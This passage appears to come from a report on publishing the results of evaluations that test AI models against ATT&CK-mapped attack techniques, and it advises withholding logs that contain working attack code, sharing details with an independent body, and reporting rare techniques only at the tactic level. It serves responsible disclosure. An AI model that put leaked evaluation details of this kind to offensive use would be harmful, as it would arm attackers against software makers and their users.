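Other people can relabel the runs if they have complete logs, but the log of a successful run may contain working attack code or reveal an unfixed flaw. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. That body could keep the logs and relabel the runs after each new version of ATT&CK.

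In the public version, the evaluator can usually release the entry's ID, the difficulty grade, the number of successes and refusals, and a sentence on how the model failed, because none of this shows an attacker how to do anything. When sharing more detail with defenders, the evaluator can label Attack Flow diagrams to show how widely recipients may share them, though a label can't stop someone from leaking the diagram.

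Even a plain table of results could help attackers choose the best model for a job. For common techniques this risk is small, because attackers can easily test the models themselves, and defenders also benefit from the results. Evaluators have a stronger reason to withhold details when a model succeeds with a dangerous method that few people know about. They could then tell the affected software makers first, report the result only at the level of the tactic, and state that they have withheld the technique.
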